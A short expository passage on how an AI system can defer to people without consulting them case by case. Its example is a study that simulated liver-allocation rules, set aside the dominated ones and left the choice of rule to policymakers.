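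An AI system can also defer to people without stopping to ask them about each case. Wang describes how Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of possible rules for allocating donated livers. Sharing livers over longer distances gives the sickest patients more equal access, but it increases transport time and the risk to the organ. The researchers eliminated rules that did worse than another on the outcomes they measured, and left the choice among the rest to policymakers. Once policymakers choose a rule, it ranks the patients for each new liver automatically. People fill the gap once, in public, and can revise the rule later, so nobody has to debate regional fairness while a liver is waiting.
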